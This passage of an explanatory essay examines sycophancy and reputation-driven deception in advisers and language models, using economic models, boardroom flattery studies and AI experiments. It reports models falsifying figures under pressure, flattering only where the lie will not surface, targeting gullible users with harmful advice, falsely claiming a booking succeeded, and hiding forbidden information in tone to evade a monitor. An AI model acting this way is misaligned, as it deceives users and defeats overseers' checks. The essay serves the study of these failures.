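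He finds that an adviser's concern for reputation can also help the listener. A bad adviser that cares about its reputation may give less biased advice, and what the listener learns about the adviser in the first period helps in the second. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm done by honest advisers who shade the truth.

The result depends on the listener suspecting a bias in one known direction. If the bad adviser wanted the opposite of whatever the listener wanted, as in Sobel's model, honest advisers would have no reason to avoid either answer. Advisers could also safely tell the truth if they could prove what their evidence was, as they can with the coffee sums but not with a judgement of the founder's talent. Morris adds that honest advice is more likely to survive if the good adviser likes telling the truth for its own sake, because that adviser then has a reason not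 to lie that doesn't depend on what the listener believes.

The table above would look the same if the founder suspected flattery instead of a payment. Someone who has heard that chatbots praise everything will trust one a little less when it praises a plan, even if the plan later succeeds, and more when it finds fault. A model that managed its reputation with such users might criticise good work, which would look like independence on a sycophancy test. In *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2015) show that reputational concerns can also lead unbiased experts to deliberately take an unpopular position.

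An honest adviser can also lose trust by reporting a truth that flatters it. Suppose the founder asks how many of its last 20 forecasts were right, and the true answer is all 20. The founder believes that 90% of advisers report their records honestly, and that only 1% of honest advisers have a perfect record, while half of dishonest ones claim to. On hearing "20 out of 20", the founder should lower the probability that this adviser is honest from 90% to about 15%. If 15% of honest advisers have a record of 17 and only 5% of dishonest ones would claim it, hearing "17 out of 20" would instead raise the probability to about 96%. The adviser can therefore look more honest by lying, at least until the founder checks the records. The more it values the founder's future trust, the more tempting this lie becomes.

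### Experts who want to look well informed

An adviser may also have no hidden interest and want only to seem good at its job. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that this motive usually doesn't produce accurate reports, even if someone later checks them against what happened.

In the simplest version of the model, an expert has private evidence about which of two outcomes will happen. Better experts have more accurate evidence, but the expert doesn't know their own ability. An evaluator hears the expert's prediction, sees the outcome and revises their opinion of the expert. The expert reports honestly only when neither outcome is too likely in advance. If the expert's evidence is right 70% of the time on average, the probability of each outcome beforehand must be between 30% and 70%.

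Suppose everyone thinks the coffee business has an 80% chance of surviving the year, and the expert's evidence points to failure. Combining the two, the expert should put survival at about 63%, so an expert who wants to be right will predict survival whatever the private evidence suggests. Every other expert in this position will do the same, and the founder learns nothing from any of them. The evidence would have been useful, because a fall from 80% to 63% might stop someone from borrowing £15,000.

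Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when evidence is a matter of degree, experts who care about their reputation cannot be completely honest under nearly all combinations of prior beliefs and rewards for reputation, except with some special kinds of evidence. In their main examples, experts lean towards what people already expect, because an extreme prediction looks poorly informed.

Suppose everyone expects 100 new subscribers, the expert's own evidence points to 200, and the two deserve equal weight, so the best estimate is 150. If the founder takes the expert's word for what the evidence showed, the expert does best by claiming it pointed to 150. The founder then averages this with the expected 100 and plans for 125.

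A founder who understands the expert's incentives won't take the figure at face value. In *Professional Advice*, an earlier paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999), the expert can credibly convey only the direction of the evidence, not its strength, which here means whether it points to more or fewer than 100. If the expert's payoff rises in proportion to reputation, the expert doesn't benefit from this loss of information either, because the average payoff is the same as it would be with full honesty.

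Greater patience wouldn't help, and neither would a higher chance of discovery in the threshold model's sense. The evaluator in these models always learns the outcome but never sees the evidence the expert had when making the prediction. Adding more experts doesn't remove the problem either, if each has independent evidence and cares about their reputation relative to the others.

This kind of distortion can resemble sycophancy, since the expected answer is often the one the user already believes. But an expert who is confident that the user is wrong has a reason to disagree, because the outcome will show who was right. Experts are most tempted to agree when they think the common view is probably correct but have some evidence against it. This is also when a user would benefit most from hearing that evidence.

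In a laboratory experiment described in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani asked people to report private information to evaluators, who then compared the reports with what had happened. Reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain in advance, and when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth. Both results match the standard theory's predictions, but the experiment also found two patterns that the theory doesn't predict.

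### Flattery among company directors

Corporate boards offer a human comparison because flatterers and their targets meet repeatedly and the rewards can take years. For *Flattery will get you everywhere (especially if you are a male caucasian)*, Westphal and Stern (2007) surveyed 760 outside directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work for it. Emerald's *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make for influence* reports that the directors came from 300 randomly selected companies.

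The researchers then followed the directors for two years, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Butter Your Way to the Top*. They recorded who joined another board where a fellow director was chief executive or sat on the nominating committee. Ingratiation with fellow directors was the strongest predictor of further appointments. Giving chief executives advice and information also helped. Directors who did more to monitor and control management received fewer appointments, although this is a large part of a board's job. Women and members of ethnic minorities gained less than white men from ingratiation and giving advice, and lost more by monitoring.

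In the threshold model, directors who flattered colleagues to advance their careers over those two years seem to have judged correctly that p and v were small enough for flattery to be worthwhile. The study was not an experiment, so directors who ingratiated themselves may also have been more sociable or better connected in ways the survey did not measure. An appointment also shows favour more than esteem, since people may promote a colleague whose judgement they don't much respect.

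Skilled flatterers also reduce their chance of being discovered. In 2010 Stern and Westphal studied managers and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies and found that subtle flattery was more likely to lead to board appointments. According to the abstract on Social Science Space, this is because subtle flattery is less likely to make people suspect the flatterer's motives. Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Sweet Talk* lists some methods, such as holding off before agreeing, praising a manager to the manager's friends, and beginning a compliment by saying that it may embarrass the person. The first method is especially relevant to the study of chatbots, because a test that records only an early disagreement would count it as candour.

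Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set Up for a Fall*, studied how flattery affected the people who received it. In January 2001 they sent surveys to the chief executives of 1,350 US companies with sales of more than $100 million. They also surveyed 7,683 directors and senior managers who might have flattered those executives, of whom 3,135 replied. The final sample had 451 chief executives, all of whom stayed in their jobs for at least three more years.

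The researchers asked the potential flatterers how often they had exaggerated. Over 12 months, the average respondent had slightly exaggerated a compliment about the chief executive's strategic insight 3.64 times and had agreed with an opinion they didn't fully share 3.31 times. The true figures may well be higher, because respondents were reporting their own mildly embarrassing behaviour. The chief executives' counts of compliments closely matched the flatterers' counts of exaggerated ones, so they had evidently noticed the compliments, though they may not have noticed the exaggeration.

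Much of this flattery would be hard to call a lie. In preliminary interviews with 23 managers and directors, one manager described praising a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period. The manager left out that industry conditions had improved at the same time, which might have been the main reason for the recovery.

Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing chief executives' ratings of their own strategic judgement and leadership with the ratings the other managers and directors gave them. They then tracked changes in company strategy over the next two years, such as changes in spending on research and advertising. Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, which made them less likely to change strategy when their company was doing badly. Further analyses suggested that poor performance then lasted longer, and that the chief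 executive might eventually be more likely to lose the job.

These are statistical associations from surveys, though the researchers controlled for factors including earlier flattery, company performance and friendships. They also controlled for colleagues' opinions of the chief executives' ability, in case the most flattered ones were worse at their jobs.

The coffee founder could trace the losses to the adviser who praised the plan, but a chief executive can't tell from bad results which colleague's compliments contributed to them. Park and colleagues argue that overconfident executives tend to blame the economy or their subordinates, which would also protect the flatterer. They also cite research showing that people readily spot flattery aimed at someone else but are less suspicious of flattery aimed at themselves, and that people scrutinise a compliment less if they have heard it from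 others. So flattery can make its own discovery less likely, and more so when several people flatter the same person.

### What does a longer horizon deter?

An adviser who wants lasting esteem has a reason to avoid lies that users will discover, recognise as lies and hold against it, as long as the gain from lying is small compared with the value of the relationship. The false reassurance about the coffee sums meets these conditions. Praise for the founder's instinct doesn't, because nothing will contradict it. Leaving out the industry's recovery probably doesn't either, since the listener may learn about the recovery without learning that the flatterer knew about it.

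Patience also gives an adviser new reasons to be dishonest. An adviser that cared only about today would not spend months earning trust in order to exploit it, recommend against useful advertising to avoid suspicion, or understate a perfect record. Each of these sacrifices something now (a quick gain, a good decision or credit for good work) for the adviser's later standing.

A more patient adviser is more reluctant to tell a new lie, but it will also go further to hide flattery it has already given. The threshold model treats p, the chance of discovery, as fixed, though the adviser may be able to lower it. Suppose the adviser has already flattered the founder and has a 10% chance of being discovered, in which case it would lose 2 points in every later period. By persuading the founder not to ask for a second opinion, it could cut that chance to 5%. At a δ of 0.5, this is worth 0.1 points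 to the adviser, which may not be worth the effort. At a δ of 0.99, it is worth 9.9 points.

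## Which tests would tell the two patterns apart, and what have they found?

A system that manages its long-term reputation sounds like an honest adviser whenever the truth is going to come out. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the system expects to happen later and keep the rest of the question the same.

The table lists six such comparisons for a reply-level flatterer, a planner for esteem, and a system that is honest by disposition, meaning it tells the truth regardless of what it expects to gain. The predictions assume that users resent any deception they discover.

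| What the researchers change | Reply-level flatterer | Planner for esteem | Honest by disposition | Separates planner from honest system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last meeting, or first of many | Flatters in both | Flatters more at the last meeting | Candid in both | Yes |
| Error will surface tomorrow, or never | Hides it in both | Admits it only if it will surface | Admits it in both | Yes |
| User rates the reply before or after the outcome | Flatters if the rating comes before, may warn if it comes after | Warns in both | Warns in both | No |
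| Memory of the user on or off | Suits its flattery to the user if memory is on | Flatters users who seem not to mind | Same judgement, perhaps in another tone | Sometimes |
| User alone, or with an audience | Pleases whoever does the rating | Changes its answer if the audience's esteem matters | Same judgement | Yes |
| Stakes stay low, or rise late in the relationship | Flatters at every stage | Accurate on small questions, may deceive on the large one | Accurate throughout | Yes, but only at the end |

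### The reasons behind the predictions

At the first of many meetings about the coffee plan, the planner gives the warning to protect the founder's later esteem for it. At a last meeting it has no later esteem to protect, so it can praise the plan. The flatterer praises the plan both times, and the honest system warns both times. Researchers would also have to rule out gossip, since even at a last meeting a planner might care what the founder tells other customers.

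The free first month makes a cleaner test. The founder asks whether the offer did any harm. In one case the system knows that tomorrow's report will show the cancellations, and in the other it knows that the records no longer exist. The planner denies the harm if the records are gone but may confess if the report is coming. The flatterer considers only the current conversation, so it denies the harm in both cases, while the honest system admits it in both. The founder has to ask directly, because even an honest adviser might volunteer an urgent problem sooner than an old one.

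Changing when the founder rates the reply mainly affects the flatterer. If the founder rates it after seeing the accounts, a flatterer that tries to predict its score has a reason to warn, but one that agrees only out of habit will keep agreeing. The honest system warns regardless of when the rating comes. The planner does too, because it expects the founder to see the accounts either way.

Tests involving memory are harder to interpret because the flatterer and the planner can both use a record of the user. The planner is as candid as the honest system with a founder who hates flattery, but may look just like the flatterer with one who enjoys it. The honest system should reach the same verdict with or without the record, unless the record contains a fact relevant to the question.

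For the audience test, suppose an accountant silently joins the call, but only the founder rates the reply. The flatterer still praises the plan, but the planner warns the founder about the bad sums because the accountant will notice them and remember who missed them. The honest system might soften its wording to spare the founder embarrassment, so researchers should score the verdict and ignore the tone.

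A test of rising stakes would have some founders ask about the £15,000 loan at the first meeting and others only after months of accurate answers to small questions. The planner, like the adviser with the secret commission, has more credibility to exploit in the second case. The flatterer backs the loan whenever the founder wants it, and the honest system judges it on the figures. A system that stays accurate may still be a planner for which the stakes were too low.

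Researchers need to measure both how often a system deceives and how much that rate changes when the deception will be exposed. Suppose a flatterer hides its errors 70% of the time and a mostly honest system hides them 5% of the time, whether or not the errors will surface later. Neither responds to the prospect of exposure, so only the overall rate distinguishes them. A system managing its long-term reputation might hide errors 15% of the time when they will surface and 60% of the time when they won't. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) calls for this kind of test, with pairs of situations that differ in one detail and a theory of when deception would benefit the system. It criticizes much earlier work for relying on anecdotes or lacking control conditions.

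The system must also expect the user to punish a lie. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses repeated advice in which the listener has no other source of information. The threat of ignoring an adviser caught lying would deter lies, but carrying it out would leave the listener uninformed, so both have reason to reconcile. When the theory allows for reconciliation, the listener can no longer get the best outcome that the threat would otherwise support. An experiment should therefore give the founder another adviser to turn to. Otherwise, a system that plans ahead may lie because it expects to be forgiven.

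### LH-Deception

In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a long working relationship between two language models. One model, the performer, acts as a consultant to a start-up that sells data-analysis software, and the other, the supervisor, reviews its work. The performer has 14 tasks, from a market analysis to a launch plan. The tasks build on one another, so an invented figure in the third can cause trouble in the ninth.

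The performer gets up to three attempts at a task. After each attempt, the supervisor, GPT-5-mini, updates three scores from −1 to 1: trust in the performer, satisfaction with the work and comfort with the relationship. The supervisor passes the task once the satisfaction score reaches 0.2. About half the tasks include an unexpected event, such as missing data or an order from the chief executive to call the product ten times better than its rivals. Each event has four versions, from low pressure to critical.

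After each run, GPT-5 read the whole history as an auditor and marked the deceptive replies. Its instructions were to set aside honest mistakes and look for a plausible intent to mislead. As a check, three human experts labelled 155 replies. Cohen's kappa between the auditor and the experts was 0.732, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Xu and colleagues ran eleven models 20 times each, with the same sequences of events for every model. All eleven date from 2024 or 2025.

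| Model | Replies judged deceptive | Supervisor's average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4 | 29.7% | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 31.3% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.5% | −0.21 |
| o3 | 41.4% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 235B | 58.3% | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | −0.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65.2% | −0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.1% | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 79.3% | −0.90 |

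The auditor sorted deception into falsification, concealment and equivocation. Falsification was the main type, making up 60–72% of GPT-4o's deception, depending on the kind of event, and 75–88% of DeepSeek V3.1's. In one case, Qwen3 attributed 33% of customer departures to software compatibility and cited a file that didn't contain the figure.

Deception became more common as pressure rose. DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate climbed from 20.7% at low pressure to 47.8% at critical pressure. GPT-4o's rose from 45.8% at low pressure to 64.7% at high pressure, then fell to 50.6% at critical pressure, where it tended to mention the risk of unreliable work. The fall may be due to chance, since the standard errors for GPT-4o are as large as 15 points.

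The auditor also found more deception when it could read the whole history. When it could read only the reply just after each event, the deception rates it found were 7.1 points lower on average across four models, and 12.6 points lower for GPT-4o. A test that covers only that reply can therefore miss a good deal of deception.

Supervisors generally trusted the more deceptive models less, an outcome that a model planning for long-term esteem would want to avoid. But o3 deceived about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and earned more trust, and gpt-oss-120b lost far less trust than GPT-4o despite deceiving more. Some of the link between deception and lower trust comes from the study's design, because the supervisor and the auditor had similar instructions to treat undisclosed outside information as deception.

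This design can't separate planning from a reaction to pressure. Xu and colleagues varied how hard the performer's situation was, but not how long it expected to work for the supervisor or whether anyone would check its figures. A model that invents numbers whenever a task gets difficult would produce the same results as one that invents them to protect its standing. The models that needed more attempts also deceived more (a correlation of 0.72). Xu and colleagues link this to weaker ability.

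The auditor did not see the performer's private reasoning and inferred intent partly from the presence of an incentive. Xu and colleagues considered removing the events to get a baseline in which the performer had no reason to lie, but they argue that difficult, connected tasks and a supervisor to satisfy would still create an incentive.

One of their cases is evidence against skilful reputation management. The supervisor asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to say which round an older document came from. Two tasks later, Gemini said it had "internalized" the sourcing rules and broke this rule again. After another complaint, it did the same in the thirteenth task. A system that managed its reputation well would have fixed a fault the supervisor was already watching for.

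A few changes would turn the simulation into a test of planning. Researchers can already replay a run with the same events and vary only the pressure. They could likewise keep the events the same and, after the seventh task, tell the performer either that the supervisor is leaving or that an outside accountant will check every figure.

### Repeated games with a stated ending

Experiments with repeated games vary how long players can expect the game to continue, though most measure cooperation instead of honesty. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. The researchers told the models the chance that the match would end after each round.

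If δ is the chance that the match continues, endless cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ), and defecting against an opponent that never forgives is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore better when δ is above 0.5, by the same reasoning as in the threshold model for advice. It can be the better strategy when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
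|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini behaved much as a planner would, while GPT-4o mini cooperated most when future rounds were least likely. But the researchers ran each tournament only once, and successful strategies multiplied between phases, so the models also faced different opponents. Because the instructions told the models to maximise their score, Gemini's result shows that a model can take the future into account when its instructions give it a reason to, but not whether it would do so for the sake of a user's good opinion.

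In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only what models were told about the future. They gave seven families of small open models, at three stages of training, identical records of past play. One prompt said this was the final round. The other said there was a 99% chance of another round, later players would see the move, and the goal was to maximise points over the long run.

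In their trust game, an investor decides whether to invest, and two trustees say whether they would return some of the proceeds. Cooperation averaged 73.9% in the final round and 75.4% when play was likely to continue, a smaller difference than the variation between model families. The prospect of more rounds had a larger effect in a game about sharing a limited resource, where restraint rose from 43.9% to 59.0%. Among models that had been through preference or reward training, the rise was 25.1 points. In a game where players gain by undercutting one another's claims, the prospect of more rounds led them to undercut more.

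These results don't suggest a general habit of guarding a reputation. Even the rise in restraint may not be due to the length of the game, because the two prompts also differed in the stated goal and the visibility of moves.

Liu and colleagues also found that past rounds affect models' behavior even when no future rounds remain. In the final round of a game about contributing to a common pot, a player earns more by keeping its money, whatever happened earlier. Showing the models the earlier rounds still lowered their contributions by 12 to 16 points on average, though model families varied widely. Across the six games with a simple choice between cooperating and not, letting trained models see 40 past rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by about 8 to 11 points. Turning memory on can therefore change a model's behavior even if the model isn't planning ahead.

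Researchers also have to make sure the models know when the game will end. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) judged cooperation against what theory predicts when both players know the last possible round, but the prompts never said that every game had 15 rounds. The corrected version reports cooperation of 89–95%, sustained to the end, and no longer treats it as a departure from the theory.

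In these games everyone sees each move, so a model can be selfish but can't hide it. An adviser has private knowledge, so the chance of discovery matters as much as the length of the relationship. *DecepEval* (2026), which gave AI agents an inducement to deceive, offers indirect evidence on discovery. It found a deception rate of 37.2% in software engineering, where tests can expose a false claim, and above 70% in medicine, law and finance. A planner would produce this pattern, but the fields differ in many other ways, and an honest agent can also learn of its own mistake from a failed test. A better experiment would give agents the same task and change only whether anyone will run the tests.

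### Other explanations for the same answers

A model may give way to a user simply because it isn't sure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked a model each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and counted the model as certain if it always gave the same answer. They then suggested a new, wrong option and asked the model to choose between it and its original answer. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when certain and 21.9% when uncertain. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7.0% and 77.2%.

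Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model switches its answer despite being certain. They attribute this to training, though they didn't compare the models with versions from before that training. Their result matters for every row of the table. If the founder gives clearer figures in the "first of many" version, the model may be more certain of its calculations and hold firm for that reason alone. The models also tended to give way more to people who claimed expertise, so an accountant who speaks up in the audience test gives the model evidence as well as an audience.

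Even a confident model might treat the user's opinion as information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, using questions that four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had answered correctly. They added a claim for a wrong answer and varied its source. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers sided with the source more often than with the user. The user still had some special influence, since an unsupported claim swayed the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

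Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also ran a version of the audience test. They told a model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases. If the model were seeking approval, either for this reply or for later, the shift should have differed, so the result is evidence against both motives as the main cause of these errors. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of flattery, because the researchers told the models in both conditions that only correctness counted, which may have removed the reason to please the user. There is also less room for kindness in answering a quiz question than in responding to a founder whose life savings are at stake.

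Imitation is harder to rule out. People often confess just before they are found out, and training data contains many accounts of this. A model could copy that pattern and appear to be planning. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents limit what memorised strategies can explain, but writing on the prisoner's dilemma also discusses at length how the chance of another round should affect a player's choices.

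One way around this problem is to test situations where human custom and the planner's interests conflict. At a farewell, for example, people sometimes say frankly what they had been holding back, whereas a planner has less reason than ever to be frank. Another way is to signal the future with an arbitrary code that the model learned only for the experiment, so that it has no examples of manners from ordinary writing to copy.

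A model may also realise that it is being tested. It would then have no reason to believe that nobody will ever discover the error, because researchers will read its answer. A planner would therefore confess in both versions and look honest. This possibility makes an honest result less reassuring, but lying only when exposure seems impossible is still good evidence of planning.

### Written reasoning and internal measurements

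Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can show whether they considered the future. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 explanations and used two models to label a tenth of them for references to the time horizon and the opponent's strategy. They conclude that reasoning about these helped determine the moves.

A model can mention the future in its explanation and still misjudge it. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini wrote that it should go for points in the short term, and defected. Its opponent's strategy was to copy the other player's last move but sometimes forgive a defection, so cooperating would have earned Gemini more on average.

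A model's reasoning can also help distinguish a lie from a mistake. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models announce a move and may then make a different one, and a judge rates their reasoning on a five-level scale of awareness that they are deceiving. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) scores deceptive behaviour and deceptive intention separately, and reports that the two are positively correlated. Neither measure shows whether a model deceives in order to be well regarded later. To test that, researchers would look for reasoning such as "the founder will see the accounts in March", delete the sentence, let the model continue, and see whether the warning disappears. If the warning stays, the sentence may not have influenced it.

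A model's written reasoning may also leave out what drives its answer, so internal measurements are useful. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad searched two small open models for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that contributed most to deference to users' false beliefs. They set 1,000 of these weights to zero, out of billions. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general ability, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original search with different examples. This suggests that the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

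The same method could test for planning. Researchers would find and remove the weights that make a model more candid when it expects to meet the user again. If the model is a planner, its candour at first meetings should then fall to the level it shows at last meetings. An honest system should have few such weights. The search would have to use advice like the coffee plan, because Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent sign that the weights behind deference on factual questions also support excessive praise of a user's work.

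## What happens when models are trained on later or longer-run approval?

Developers could try to fix reply-level sycophancy by collecting ratings later, once users know how the advice turned out. An invented example shows how much that might help. Three advisers each meet a founder for three sessions about a plan like the coffee subscription, and the founder rates each session from 0 to 1. By the second session, the accounts show that the plan loses money.

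One adviser praises everything, and another is candid about everything, including the loss on each subscriber and the founder's dull sales pitch. A third flatters only about flaws that will not be discovered. It mentions the loss, because the accounts will show it, but calls the founder a gifted salesperson, because nothing will contradict that.

| Policy | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Total |
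|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery always | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Candour | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Flattery only where the flaw will not surface | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

If training counts only the first session, candour comes last. If it counts all three, candour beats constant flattery by 2.0 to 1.4, but selective flattery still wins with 2.8. With a discount factor γ, candour overtakes constant flattery when γ + γ² exceeds 1, which means γ above about 0.62. It never overtakes selective flattery, which has the higher rating in every session.

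For candour to earn the highest total rating, the developers would have to expose hidden flattery. Suppose a check after the first session exposes the selective flatterer with probability q, and exposure cuts its later ratings from 0.9 to 0.2. Its expected total is then 2.8 − 1.4q, which falls below 2.0 only if the check succeeds more than 57% of the time.

### Training on the approval of simulated users

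Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win approval from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations and other language models rated its replies as a user might. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the best conversations and avoid the worst. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

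At first the model almost always behaved well, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged a recovering addict to take heroin before an important evening at work. It agreed strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme. When a booking system returned an error the user couldn't see, the model said the booking had gone through.

One of the four settings tested something close to delayed approval. Users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, made a decision, and then kept rating the conversation. The simulation was designed so that users who chose the harmful option enjoyed it, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the dangers. In one conversation it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of anti-rejection medicine, and the patient came back delighted. Later feedback helps only if it comes after the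 harm appears, and this rating came before any damage to the transplant could show, so it rewarded the bad advice.

Williams and colleagues then made most users resistant to flattery. In the therapy conversations, the model could read a memory of earlier exchanges that hinted at the user's character. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users and treated everyone else properly. It helped one angry chef look for the causes of his temper, but when the same message came from a chef whom the memory described as gullible, it told him to assert his dominance over his staff and wife.

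A simple example shows why 2% is enough. Suppose a harmful reply gets a reward of 1 from a gullible user and −1 from anyone else, while good advice gets 0 from both. If the model can't tell users apart, harmful replies average −0.96 and training discourages them. If it can, it can give harmful replies only to gullible users, getting 1 from each and losing nothing elsewhere. In further experiments with equal numbers of both kinds of user, similar targeting could develop from slight differences in the first message, or from the second message when the first didn't reveal the kind of user.

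The model withheld flattery where it would have backfired, which looks strategic, but a rule such as "agree if the memory describes someone gullible" would produce the same behaviour without any plan. When the researchers let the model reason in private, some of its reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, the model convinced itself that whatever earned approval was good for the user.

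Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both worked poorly. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, but the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations barely fell. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, and no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, after failing to get a film festival pass for a user worried about subtitles, it suggested trying a shorter film first. The researchers point out that users would probably have discovered the lie eventually. Users had little chance of noticing the nudge, so the filter had moved the model from the first adviser's kind of dishonesty towards the third's.

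Ordinary tests missed much of this. On a benchmark of sycophantic answers, where a higher score is worse, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training with 2% of users exploitable. Adding safety examples lowered a therapy-trained model's score to 0.06, so it looked better than the original model even though it still encouraged users to harm themselves.

These experiments used only simulated users, whose feedback the researchers designed to be exploitable, so the results can't show how many real users would reward such replies. They suggest, however, that a low average rate offers little protection when a model has a memory of each user.

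### Rating advice after the outcome

A rating given before the outcome is known partly reflects the rater's prediction of it, which the advice may have shaped. Suppose a founder's plan has a 10% chance of success, and success is worth 1 to the founder, failure −1 and not investing 0. A flattering reply that raises the founder's confidence to 90% makes investing look worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. A candid reply that persuades the founder not to invest is worth 0. If the founder rates the advice after the outcome instead, the flattering reply scores 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, on average, and the candid reply still scores 0.

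Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a training method on this difference. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people act on bad advice to collect their ratings would be unethical, so the method simulates what follows. A language model plays the customer and makes a decision, a simulator produces the result, and a rater compares the assistants' service only after that. The simulator can determine the result of a purchase without reading the assistant's sales talk, so although it may make mistakes, the assistant can't improve the simulated result by exaggerating.

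In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, an assistant in an online shop could see all the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. They scored the customer's true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the customer paid. When they trained a model on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true benefit fell below zero. The model told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the products supported 8K, though none did. When they trained it on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true benefit rose together, and the model correctly reported that no product had the feature. Restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

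A language model supplied all the training ratings. To see how people would respond, Liang and colleagues had 200 participants each shop with one of two trained assistants and give a rating before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
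| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is the best evidence in this area that later feedback can make a model more honest, and it fits the middle row of the opening example. The effect also extended slightly beyond shopping. On a general sycophancy test, where lower scores mean less sycophancy, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the hindsight version scored 0.667.

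The shop is a poor test of the bottom row because the outcome exposed most of the lies that mattered, though it left some gaps. In the study with people, buyers learned whether a product met their requirement but not whether a cheaper one would have done the same. A customer steered to a suitable television at twice the necessary price would get a true benefit of 0.5 and see no reason to complain. Customers who bought nothing learned nothing further, so an assistant that wrongly put them off a good product would also escape blame. Liang and colleagues tried showing the rater the full facts during training, which brought satisfaction and true benefit closer together. That requires someone to know the facts, and nobody fully knows the coffee founder's talents.

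Nor do the results reveal whether the hindsight-trained assistant was disposed to honesty or had only learned which lies come out.

### Approval from an overseer who looks ahead

Feedback on outcomes can also reward a system for arranging the outcome. MONA, the training method that credits each action only with its own immediate reward, is designed to prevent this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The reward for a step is

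immediate reward + the overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how much the step will help later on. The system can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on loan applications. A model first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

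With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it described the same finances with suspicion, and the second step used that tone to reject the loan. The monitor detected almost none of this. The model trained with MONA had the same rewards at each step, but the first step got no credit for the second step's success. Its decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality, and changing the nationality hardly affected them.

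The researchers then replaced the overseer's estimate with an actual result by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the decision model and using that model's success as approval. When they did this, the hidden signal came back. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a concrete risk of the kind of hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues propose. In ranking ways of producing approval by safety, Farquhar and colleagues place an overseer's own prediction near the top and simulated outcomes in the lower half.

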